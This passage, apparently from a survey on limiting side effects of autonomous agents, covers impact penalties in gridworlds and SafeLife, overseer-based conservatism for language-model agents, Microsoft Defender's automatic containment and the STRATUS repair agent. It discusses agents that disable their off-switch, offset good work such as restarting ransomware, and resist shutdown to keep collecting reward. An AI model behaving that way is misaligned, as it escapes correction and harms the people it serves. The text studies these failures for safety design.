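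The penalty for deletion includes the last row, even though deletion makes that goal easier. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that disables its off-switch is better able to pursue almost any goal than one that gets switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

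### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The early experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues tested five:

- a crate that the agent can push irretrievably into a corner;
- a person it can bump into;
- an off-switch it can disable;
- a vase on a conveyor belt, which it earns a reward for rescuing and might then put back;
- a pallet on its way to a person, which it should not block.

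The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board. Those that used attainable utility had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, compared with doing nothing at each step | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
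| Attainable utility, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A standard learning agent with no penalty failed the first three tests. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned without a model also failed the off-switch test, because it looked only one step ahead. In a separate test on the crate board, as few as five random goals were enough. This is the most surprising result, since none of those goals described the harm. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because breaking something usually interferes with many goals at once.

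*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red patterns. The board also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect its reward. A side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent. A small disturbance can spread, so the agent may destroy a distant pattern.

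In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress each view of the board into one number, and used that number as the agent's only auxiliary goal. They did this because random goals over boards with billions of states would have been too hard to learn. The table compares the trained agents with agents that had no penalty.

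| Task | Task reward | Side effects remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 11% higher | 39% |

These results show that the method can reduce side effects without a list of harms, sometimes with no loss in task performance. But the results vary a lot. In further runs on the first task, the same default settings left just over half of the side effects. Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same boards used to train them, usually eight at a time. Adding more auxiliary goals unexpectedly made the results worse, and with a high λ the agent stopped moving altogether.

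All these boards were also easier than a network in one important way, because no intruder was hiding on them. Turner and colleagues had not tested the method on problems where the agent cannot see the whole state.

### What to compare the world with

The failures in the gridworld table come mostly from the choice of baseline. Three are common.

The starting-state baseline compares the system with how it was when the agent began, so it also counts changes that other people or natural processes make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because nobody can get it back once the customer has eaten it. On an online shop's order server, each new order changes the database, so an agent could reduce its penalty by blocking customers.

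In SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley penalised an agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. The agent's task was to remove patterns on a board where yellow cells kept appearing at random. The penalty reduced damage to green cells only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Disruption of the yellow cells rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new growth to keep the board as it had been. The agent also took an average of 988 steps instead of 131.

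The do-nothing baseline, or inaction baseline, compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Changes made by customers happen in both cases, so they add no penalty. But the baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In the conveyor-belt test, the vase would have broken without the agent. After rescuing the vase and collecting the reward, the agent is penalised for every step the vase stays intact, so it puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, suppose a defender earns 1 point for stopping ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. If the agent then loses 0.05 points a step because the healthy files differ from the baseline, it loses 5 points over 100 steps and would score higher by restarting the ransomware.

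The stepwise do-nothing baseline prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it moves the rescued vase, and afterwards the intact vase is part of the baseline. This comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the fall is part of the baseline. Designers therefore add rollouts, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it acted and then did nothing for several steps, and compares that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start.

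Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent harm that its earlier action set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. A repair agent could make the same mistake with a firewall. Suppose it opens a port for maintenance, with a predicted penalty of 0.5, and closing the port takes effort worth 0.01. The total is 0.51 if it closes the port and 0.50 if it leaves the port open to an intruder.

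Victoria Krakovna argues in the forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) that this trade-off is real. Undoing an action's effects is good if they were only a means to completing the task, as with the open door, and bad if they were the purpose of the task, as with the rescued vase. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo effects in either case. Krakovna proposes going back to the do-nothing baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent receives it for every step on which the result still holds. A defender would then receive reward for as long as the files stayed healthy.

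Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent bad offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of success. Many tasks also have no finished state to reward, and an agent that collects reward indefinitely has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious for a defender with administrator rights, since it would collect its reward by staying in control of the server.

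Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method avoids much of the need to define harm by rewarding the agent for tasks it could still do afterwards. The agent gets full credit for a future goal if it could reach that goal at least as quickly as it could have after doing nothing. An exact version of the method caused no side effects on the gridworlds where the researchers could run it, and it left the sushi alone. It ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, where an approximate version caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

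### Extensions to language-model agents

Work on language-model agents mostly uses other methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes evaluations that look for risky actions before deployment, and guards that block risky tool calls at run time. *HarvestBench* (2026) is closer to SafeLife. It tests whether a model operating a vehicle will use extra fuel to avoid running over animals when its instructions never say to protect them. Every model ran over wild animals more often than farm animals. A designer who relies on a model to judge which side effects matter therefore also accepts its priorities, which may not be ones that anyone chose.

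Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation directly. Computing Q-values for a language model's whole environment would be impractical, so they use scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |overseer i's score for a − its score for the baseline action|,

and the agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λΔ. After each action, λ changes according to

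new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of violations the operator will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment. If both are 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one action in ten is a violation.

They tested this on *MACHIAVELLI*, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 steps each in one game.

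| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by about two-fifths and the reward did not drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also decided what counted as a violation, so the rates depend partly on its judgement. In a separate coding test, the method also kept the rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets.

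Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches the target or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations. But the guarantee allows for a learning period. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and full caution requires λ = 1, the average over the first 100 actions may exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points. They say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Deleting a company's only database is an example, because the controller would become more careful only after the deletion.

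### When doing nothing is also dangerous

All of these methods except the starting-state baseline use inaction or some other designated action as the reference. During an attack, inaction can be the most harmful choice. Wainwright and Eckersley warned in 2019 that the stepwise baseline may lead agents to favour inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act", and gave the example of a driver who takes both hands off the wheel.

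For example, suppose ransomware is about to encrypt a customer database, and the auxiliary goal is to keep the database usable. Full usability has a value of 10. Isolating the server saves the data but causes some downtime, which gives a value of 8. Wiping the server removes both the ransomware and the database, which gives a value of 0. The agent uses rollouts, so it assumes it does nothing more after its first action. The penalties below are shown before scaling.

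| Action | Value if the attack is real | Penalty | Value if the alert is false | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Isolate the server | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Wipe the server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the alert is false, the penalties rank the actions correctly and discourage the needless outages that dominated the cyber-range results. If the attack is real, isolating the server is the only action that saves the data, and the only one penalised. Wiping the server has no penalty, because the attacker would have destroyed the data anyway. If the agent averages the penalties over both cases, with probability p that the attack is real, the expected penalty is 2 + 6p for isolating the server and 10 − 10p for wiping it. As the agent becomes more certain of an attack, the penalty does less to deter it from wiping the data, and above a probability of 50%, wiping has a lower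 penalty than isolating.

Krakovna and colleagues recognised a version of this in 2018. If a car is on a winding road and would crash if the agent did nothing, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparing one step at a time would avoid the database problem if the server could still be isolated a step later, but it would miss delayed effects.

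The language-model version has the same weakness. Its proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss. If an operator uses "do nothing" as the baseline during an attack and counts the attacker's damage as a loss, each damaging step raises λ. This pushes the agent further towards doing nothing, so the damage continues and λ rises again. The penalty also counts a higher safety rating the same as a lower one. If five overseers each rate isolation 9 out of 10 for safety and inaction 2, isolation incurs a penalty of 35 even though they all rated it much safer.

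### Proposed repairs

One reply is that a side-effect penalty is meant only to limit the damage an agent causes while doing its task, not to measure safety. Krakovna and colleagues write that doing nothing may have bad outcomes, but that these are not the agent's side effects because the agent did not cause them. On this view, the task reward has to make the agent defend the server. This division is coherent, but in the ransomware example the task reward must be large enough to outweigh the penalty for isolating the server, and it must also distinguish isolating the server from wiping it. A designer can write that distinction for a database, but would then have to do the same for everything else an attacker might destroy, which brings back the list the penalty was supposed to replace.

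To exclude effects it did not cause, an agent also has to know what would have happened without it, which is hard in practice. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) consider a person who knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The correct comparison depends on whether this is one of those visits, and they do not see how to make that comparison outside a simulator. It is at least as hard to know what an attacker would do next.

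Counting only losses removes the penalty for saving the database. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this with the stepwise baseline, averaging only the negative changes an action causes. This is probably an improvement for a defender, but wiping the server in the ransomware example still has no penalty. Counting only losses also removes the protection against disabling the off-switch.

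A safer reference policy deals with the problem more directly. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a baseline known to be safe, such as staying in lane for a car. If the baseline for a real ransomware attack were to isolate the server, the penalty would be 0 for isolating it and 8 each for doing nothing and wiping it. Many companies already have written procedures that could serve as baselines. But if the baseline were to isolate a machine at every alert, the agent would be penalised for leaving a healthy server alone, which is often the right choice. The rule-based defender in the Swedish trial followed much the same procedure and did worse overall than doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues call designing safe baselines an open problem that researchers must solve before using these penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

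In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen and using it as the baseline. This would save experts from writing rules for every situation. But the baseline would inherit any mistakes the simpler policy makes, including, for a defender, its responses to false alerts.

Overman and Bayati avoid the problem in their games by using the least harmful available action as the baseline and counting only the harm beyond it. This gives the right result if someone can identify that action. In the games, a language model could do so by counting the violations in about five options, but during an attack, finding the least harmful option is most of the defender's job.

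People can also teach the agent which changes matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent learns a penalty from feedback, then reduces side effects without giving up more than a set amount of task performance, called the slack. With a slack of 10%, the agent in the first example could choose quarantine, worth 0.9, over deletion, worth 1. The paper also notes that relative measures such as attainable utility protect the agent's own future options, which may differ from those of the people affected. An agent that sends customer records to an outsider can still do everything it could do before, so a penalty based on its options might be close to zero. Feedback could cover that case only if someone has shown the agent that disclosure is harmful or the agent generalises from similar examples.

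## Automatic containment in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft Defender, a commercial security product, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that cuts computers and user accounts off from customers' live networks without asking anyone first. To limit harm, Defender acts only on strong evidence, tries to keep the rest of the network running, and lets staff reverse its actions. Most of the research designs set an explicit penalty for downtime or side effects, but Microsoft's published descriptions of the feature don't mention one.

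### From signals to a decision

According to Microsoft's overview, the feature works in three stages. Defender combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains them. It uses models including neural networks, decision trees and small language models.

Combining different sources helps with the false alerts in the earlier shop example, where a sales rush could cause two in a row. Extra customers might explain odd traffic, but not a stolen password as well.

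According to Microsoft's timeline of an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22. At 09:23:20, a malicious script on the user's computer set off two detectors. Defender took 102 seconds to connect the alerts and choose a response, 14 to start it and 12 to finish, for a total of 128 seconds from the first serious alert. It isolated the computer because the malicious code was already running there and showed no sign of spreading.

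### What 99% confidence means

Microsoft defines confidence as a detector's precision:

precision = real attacks detected / (real attacks detected + false alerts).

Microsoft requires at least 99% for containment, measured on data from real customers. It tests each new detector's verdicts in audit mode before letting the detector trigger actions.

This is much stricter than the 25% at which isolating the shop's server became worthwhile. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since precision is an average over many cases, but a system this cautious will probably leave alone some attacks worth interrupting. The caution is reasonable for a product that serves both hospitals and factories, because Microsoft can't know how much harm an hour of downtime does to each. Precision also doesn't count missed attacks, so a detector that fired once a year, on the most blatant attack, could score 100%.

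Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) gives a higher threshold of more than 99.99% confidence that an attack is under way. Microsoft also reports disabling or containing 120,000 accounts in six months. A 1% error rate would mean that 1,200 of those accounts were restricted by mistake, compared with 12 at 0.01%. The two confidence figures may measure different things, because Defender can correctly detect an attack and still restrict an innocent user's account.

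### What each action blocks

The table follows Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* and the overview.

| Action | What it blocks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Traffic between that device and computers that run Defender | Staff release it |
| Isolate a device (in preview) | Nearly all its network traffic, except to security services | A time limit expires or staff release it |
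| Contain a user | Network logins, file sharing and remote desktop connections to computers that run Defender | Automatically within five days, or staff release the user |
| Disable a user | The account itself | Staff re-enable it |

Containing a user is milder than disabling the account, since the user can probably still read email. But it logs the user out of remote desktop sessions and closes every program running in them, and releasing the user later won't bring back unsaved work.

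Isolating a server may cut off more than the operator intended, because any virtual machines it hosts on Microsoft's Hyper-V software are cut off too. Automatic isolation avoids this problem because it currently applies only to workstations. Some computers that reach the internet through a proxy may not recover from isolation.

### Limits on the disruption

A domain controller is the server that checks logins for a whole network, so switching one off can stop everyone from working. That role also makes it a target, and Microsoft says that more than 78% of attacks directed by a person breach a domain controller. When Defender finds a compromised one, it blocks only certain ports and directions of traffic. It does the same for servers that assign network addresses and those that look up machine names.

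In a post on protecting critical machines, Microsoft argues that alerts on them are more likely to be real because fewer harmless events occur there. The reasoning is sound if the premise is true, but a mistake on a critical machine also does more harm. The narrower action limits that harm, which a more reliable alert can't do.

Customers can exclude particular users, groups of devices or network addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this, because Defender won't automatically contain an excluded machine if an attacker takes it over. Customers have to open a support case to turn the whole feature off.

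Defender has no setting that requires a person to approve automatic containment. Three of the five automation levels for device groups require approval before Defender cleans up certain files, but Microsoft says in its setup guide that attack disruption goes ahead at those levels without approval. A customer who wants a person to approve each containment has to turn off automatic responses for the group, which also turns off automatic investigation.

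Defender marks each disrupted incident with a yellow banner and lists its actions in a central log. A newer column, described in Microsoft's guide to the results, shows whether each restriction is still in force. Staff can undo an action at any time, but releasing a contained user requires the Global Administrator role. Microsoft tells companies to reserve that role for emergencies, so a help desk worker on the night shift probably won't have it.

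### One ransomware attack, step by step

Microsoft's 2025 article describes an attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer by a group using Akira ransomware. It doesn't report what employees lost, so the losses in the last column are inferred from the documentation.

| What the attacker did | What Defender did | What legitimate users would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Got in, presumably through the remote-access system, and tried to collect passwords from many computers | Contained User 1, an ordinary account | User 1's owner loses shared folders and open remote sessions |
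| Took over User 2, an administrator; entered a domain controller; tried to weaken the antivirus; created two administrators, Users 3 and 4 | No containment reported | Nothing yet |
| Tried to run the ransomware on the domain controller | Contained Users 2 and 3 and the computer the attacker had connected from | The real administrator loses remote access to the servers |
| Logged in as User 4 and began encrypting other computers over the network | Contained User 4 and blocked some of the domain controller's traffic | Logins should continue, but anything that needs the blocked ports stops |

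Defender blocked the encryption on every targeted computer that had Defender running. One employee's loss of access to shared folders is minor compared with a factory full of encrypted machines. The loss in the third row is more of a problem, because an administrator lost remote access just when the company needed someone to repair the servers.

Microsoft doesn't describe the release, but under its documented procedure, staff would investigate, clean the affected machines and then release them. Users 1 and 2 would regain access within five days even if staff did nothing. This prevents a forgotten restriction from locking users out indefinitely, but the attacker also regains access if nobody has changed the stolen passwords by then. If Defender has enforced a user's containment on a domain controller, releasing that user also reverses a policy change, and the domain controllers then have to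 synchronise again.

The article also leaves out the machines that didn't run Defender. Microsoft suspects that the attacker got User 2's password from one of them.

### Correct detections that still cause an outage

Automatic containment can stop people working even when it identifies every attack correctly. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how an attacker could cause Defender to lock a company out of its own network. According to CSO Online's article *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a small company network with 18 accounts and imitated an intruder at work on several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the network.

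Microsoft's precision figure might count each of these as a success, since the suspicious activity really happened, but the harm came from their combined effect. Disabling one account out of 18 is an inconvenience, while disabling the last administrator locks out the people who would undo it. Hammar and Li's cost function for replicated services accounts for this kind of harm by sharply raising the penalty once too many replicas are down. A similar rule might let Defender disable most accounts automatically but require approval for the last two administrators.

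The test was small. An intruder who already has administrator rights could disable the accounts directly, so the technique is most worrying if someone with fewer rights can use it. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can exploit such features when companies leave them unconfigured. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but recommended keeping the feature on and excluding selected users or devices where necessary. Excluding one closely guarded emergency administrator would be an easy precaution.

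Enriquez also saw a real case in spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The security analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. A log of actions doesn't help much unless the people on duty know to look at it first.

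### Acting before the attacker does

Defender has also begun to act on predictions. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an educational institution with more than 2,000 devices. The attacker used group policy, the system that sends settings to every computer on a network, to turn off Defender's protections. In response, Defender paused new policies on 700 devices. Ten minutes later the attacker tried to send out ransomware through group policy, but no machine was encrypted that way. The pause would also have delayed legitimate changes, such as an urgent security setting from the institution's own staff, but Microsoft doesn't say whether this happened.

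In a second case, an intrusion at a public-sector organisation in June and July 2025, Microsoft contained powerful accounts before anyone had misused them, because the attacker had run password-stealing tools on machines where those accounts were active. When Defender contains a user on a prediction like this, it blocks new sessions but leaves existing ones open, which suits evidence weaker than observed misuse.

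These predictions are hard to score, however, because once Defender has contained an account, nobody finds out whether the attacker would otherwise have misused it.

Microsoft is still adding automatic actions. In November 2026, it announced a preview of "vulnerability shielding", which is on by default and puts temporary restrictions on machines that lack a security update. It applies these restrictions autonomously during an attack. Defender can now also disable compromised accounts on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, so a mistake could interrupt a company's software development as well as its office network.

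### What Microsoft counts

| Microsoft's figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes | Average time to disrupt a ransomware attack | When the clock starts |
| About 97% | Devices at the educational institution that the attacker tried and failed to encrypt | How many were encrypted, and what the pause cost staff |
| 35,000 a month | Incidents disrupted | Attacks missed, and disruptions that were mistakes |
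| More than 180,000 in six months | Devices "saved" | How many would have been encrypted if Defender had done nothing |

These are all Microsoft's own figures, and some are careless. Microsoft says the likelihood of a customer suffering encryption fell by 300%, but a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%. Even so, the individual cases make it hard to doubt that Defender stops real attacks. In early 2024, attackers hit a multinational that had Defender on about 2,100 user devices and a competitor's product on about 1,000 servers. In the second wave, Defender protected more than 99% of its devices, while the attackers encrypted every server. Servers and user devices are different targets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference in outcomes is very large.

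Microsoft reports less about lost work. In one example, it found that 44% of the accounts Defender had disabled were still disabled two weeks later, and concluded that nobody needed them. That is plausible for some, but others may have belonged to people who were waiting for help or had been given a new account. The remaining 56% presumably belonged to people who did need them, and Microsoft doesn't report how long those people waited.

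### Outside tests and the missing measure

SecureIQLab (2024), a testing company, gave Defender 100% for resisting false positives because it let harmless programs and traffic through without interrupting users. Defender also scored 100% for responding to incidents and 81.25% for the accuracy of its investigations. A perfect score for resisting false positives can't rule out rare mistakes. If a product makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), or 3% after 100 trials. The test also predates automatic isolation and the predictive features.

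None of these figures is an independent measure of how much legitimate work Defender interrupts on live systems. In the Swedish trial, most of the automated defenders caused more harm through downtime than they prevented. Defender has a much higher threshold for acting, so it probably does better, but the number of attacks it stopped isn't enough to show whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

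Much of the necessary data already exists. Defender records each automatic action in a table that customers can search, with the time, the type of action and the device or account. Another table lists the connections that containment blocked. An outside team could take a random sample of actions from many companies, decide whether each contained account or device was really compromised, and add up

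hours of restriction × people affected × share of their work blocked.

The team should report mistaken and correct containments separately, since Enriquez's cases show that correct ones can also cause harm. To compare containment with taking no action, it could study customers who have opted out. They still receive the alerts, so their records would show what happened to accounts that Defender would have contained, although companies that opt out may differ from the rest.

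A sample of 1,000 actions would be enough to check the 99% figure to within about 0.6 percentage points. Checking 99.99% would take a sample of about 30,000 actions with no mistakes. Microsoft says it contains more accounts than that in two months.

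## A cloud repair agent that undoes failed actions

The research system STRATUS reverses its own mistakes, whereas Microsoft Defender leaves that to staff. STRATUS tries a repair on a cloud service, measures whether the service got worse and, if it did, restores the state from before the attempt. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under three assumptions, no repair leaves the service worse than the agent found it.

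A cloud service usually consists of many small programs spread over many machines, and at large scale some part of it is always failing. Site reliability engineers keep such services running. STRATUS is meant to do this work without them, using four agents. A detection agent notices the failure, a diagnosis agent looks for its cause, a mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. The first three rely on a large language model, but a fixed program decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents may only read from the system.

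### Scoring how bad things are

To tell whether a repair helped, STRATUS needs a number for the health of the whole service. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state as

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × lost capacity.

A service agreement is a promise to customers, such as answering 99.9% of requests within a second. Lost capacity is the number of machines that are not working properly. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can be any positive numbers. A complete crash has infinite severity. With invented weights of 1, 3 and 2, a service with four alerts, two broken agreements and one faulty machine has a severity of 4 + 6 + 2, or 12.

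Each repair is a transaction, which means that STRATUS either keeps all of it or none of it:

1. The mitigation agent records the current state.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. STRATUS compares severity before and after. If the service has not crashed and severity has not risen, it keeps the result. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The rule assumes that only one agent may change the system at a time, that undo is faithful (it restores the recorded state exactly), and that every transaction has a bounded length, here 20 commands. Chen and colleagues chose 20 after trying several limits on the number of steps. With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved no problems with a limit of three steps and about 54% with a limit of ten. The agents they tested improved little beyond 15 steps.

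The software's design helps make the assumptions true. STRATUS runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing cloud programs. Kubernetes stores a description of how the service should look and keeps adjusting the service to match. Before each change, STRATUS saves the old description of whatever it will alter. To undo a plan, it restores the saved descriptions, starting with the most recent. When the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead. It refuses some commands, such as deleting a namespace, which is a whole group of programs and settings. It also blocks commands that wait for someone to type. Without these restrictions, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have hung, and a transaction that hangs never reaches the comparison in step 3.

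### Why severity cannot end up higher

Let b be the severity when the detection agent first notices the failure. The claim is that severity is at most b whenever no transaction is in progress. The proof, by induction, shows that the claim is true at the start and that no single event can make it false.

At the start, severity equals b, so the claim is true. Suppose it is also true at some later moment. Only three things can happen next.

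- An agent reads from the system. Reading changes nothing, so severity is still at most b.
- The mitigation agent runs a plan and STRATUS keeps it. The rule allows this only if severity is no higher than before the plan, and it was at most b then.
- The mitigation agent runs a plan and STRATUS undoes it. Undo restores the exact earlier state, which had a severity of at most b.

The claim holds in all three cases, so it holds after any number of events. The same argument gives a slightly stronger result, because each plan has to at least match the severity just before it rather than the original b. Once a repair has brought severity down from 12 to 9, no later repair can leave it above 9.

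The theorem guarantees only that things will not get worse, so an agent that did nothing, or undid every repair it tried, would satisfy it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with four plans.

| Plan | Severity before, during and after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Close a machine to new work, move its programs elsewhere, start more copies | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept |
| Stop all copies of a program, update it, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept |
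| The same, but with a faulty update | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, back to 15 |
| Apply one quick fix | 15 → x | Kept if x is at most 15 |

STRATUS compares severity only at the end of a plan because severity can rise partway through a plan that works. This happens in the first two plans, so an agent that stopped at the first rise would abandon both.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In the first plan, severity is 18 for a while as people use the service. The proof doesn't account for this because it covers only the moments between transactions. The second plan stops every copy of a program, so anyone who needs that program has to wait. Suppose that in the faulty update severity is 24 for two minutes and 30 for one minute before the undo. Compared with leaving the fault alone at 15, that adds 9 × 2 + 15 × 1, or 33 severity-minutes, without fixing the fault. STRATUS may retry up to nine times,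 and ten failed attempts like this would add 330 severity-minutes, as much as leaving the original fault in place for another 22 minutes. The limit of 20 commands doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't limit how long a command takes or how high severity climbs.

Like CAGE-2's penalties, the score counts only the harms included in it, so STRATUS would keep a repair that deleted yesterday's orders if the shop then ran smoothly. STRATUS would also keep some repairs that replace one harm with another. With the weights above, a repair that clears three alerts but breaks one more service agreement leaves severity at 12, even though another group of customers now has poor service.

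In one test problem, someone had configured a program to run the wrong executable file. Kubernetes reported every component as healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. A system that checked only component health would have stopped there. STRATUS also checks alerts and test requests before it decides that a repair is finished, so it kept working, found the wrong file and replaced it.

The proof also doesn't cover changes from outside STRATUS. The lock that allows one writer at a time applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer can still change a setting, a disk can fail, or customers can arrive all at once. Suppose severity is 12 and a repair lowers it by 4. If an unrelated disk failure adds 6, the total is 14 and STRATUS undoes a good repair. If the repair instead raises severity by 4 while the end of an unrelated outage lowers it by 6, the total is 10 and STRATUS keeps a harmful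 repair. Restoring an old state can also overwrite work that somebody else has done since.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is hard when a program stores its own data or interacts with outside systems. Restoring a Kubernetes setting doesn't recall an email the service sent while the setting was wrong.

### Trials with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of staged failures in working cloud applications. With GPT-4o, it repaired 69.2% of the 13 problems in AIOpsLab and 50% of the 18 in ITBench. The agents that came with those benchmarks repaired 46.2% and 9.2% with the same model. STRATUS was slower, averaging 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the benchmark's own agent. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, STRATUS repaired 23.1% of the AIOpsLab problems.

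They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version, on the 13 AIOpsLab problems | Solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 69.2% | 812 s | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 s | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo solved one more problem than a single attempt did, and adding undo solved another six. Chen and colleagues explain that a failed repair tends to leave the system in a worse state, so the next attempt has more to fix. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that undo helps an agent succeed as well as limiting the damage. But it covers only 13 problems, at the most favourable setting of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the other four settings, the full system solved between 33% and 56% of problems.

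STRATUS solved half of the ITBench problems, with or without undo. In eight of its nine successes, it restarted the failing programs one by one, and the staged fault did not return because the software that injected it no longer recognised them. Chen and colleagues warn that restarts may not work in reality, especially if the cause is a wrong setting or faulty hardware. Excluding those eight successes, STRATUS solved one of ten problems.

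The trials measured success, time, number of steps and cost. They did not measure how badly the service ran during the failed attempts.

### Newer models and harder failures

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested STRATUS with models newer than GPT-4o on 90 problems, alongside the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. They hid the fault injector from the agents and checked that each fault was really gone, which closes the restart loophole. In half of the runs they also added noise, meaning brief, harmless disturbances such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself.

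| Agent and model | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, with noise | Diagnosed and repaired, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's top repair rate to undo and retry, but their evidence is weaker than the original trial's. Claude Code, using the same model, came within three percentage points of STRATUS, a gap that chance could explain. The two agents also differ in many ways besides undo and retry.

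Noise reduced STRATUS's repair rate with Sonnet 4.6 by 17 points and left Claude Code's unchanged. Clark and colleagues observed that all the agents tend to chase the first anomaly they find, which may be noise, but that doesn't explain why STRATUS was affected more. A passing disturbance may spoil STRATUS's before-and-after checks, causing it to undo good repairs. This would fit the proof's weakness about outside changes, but nobody seems to have tested it.

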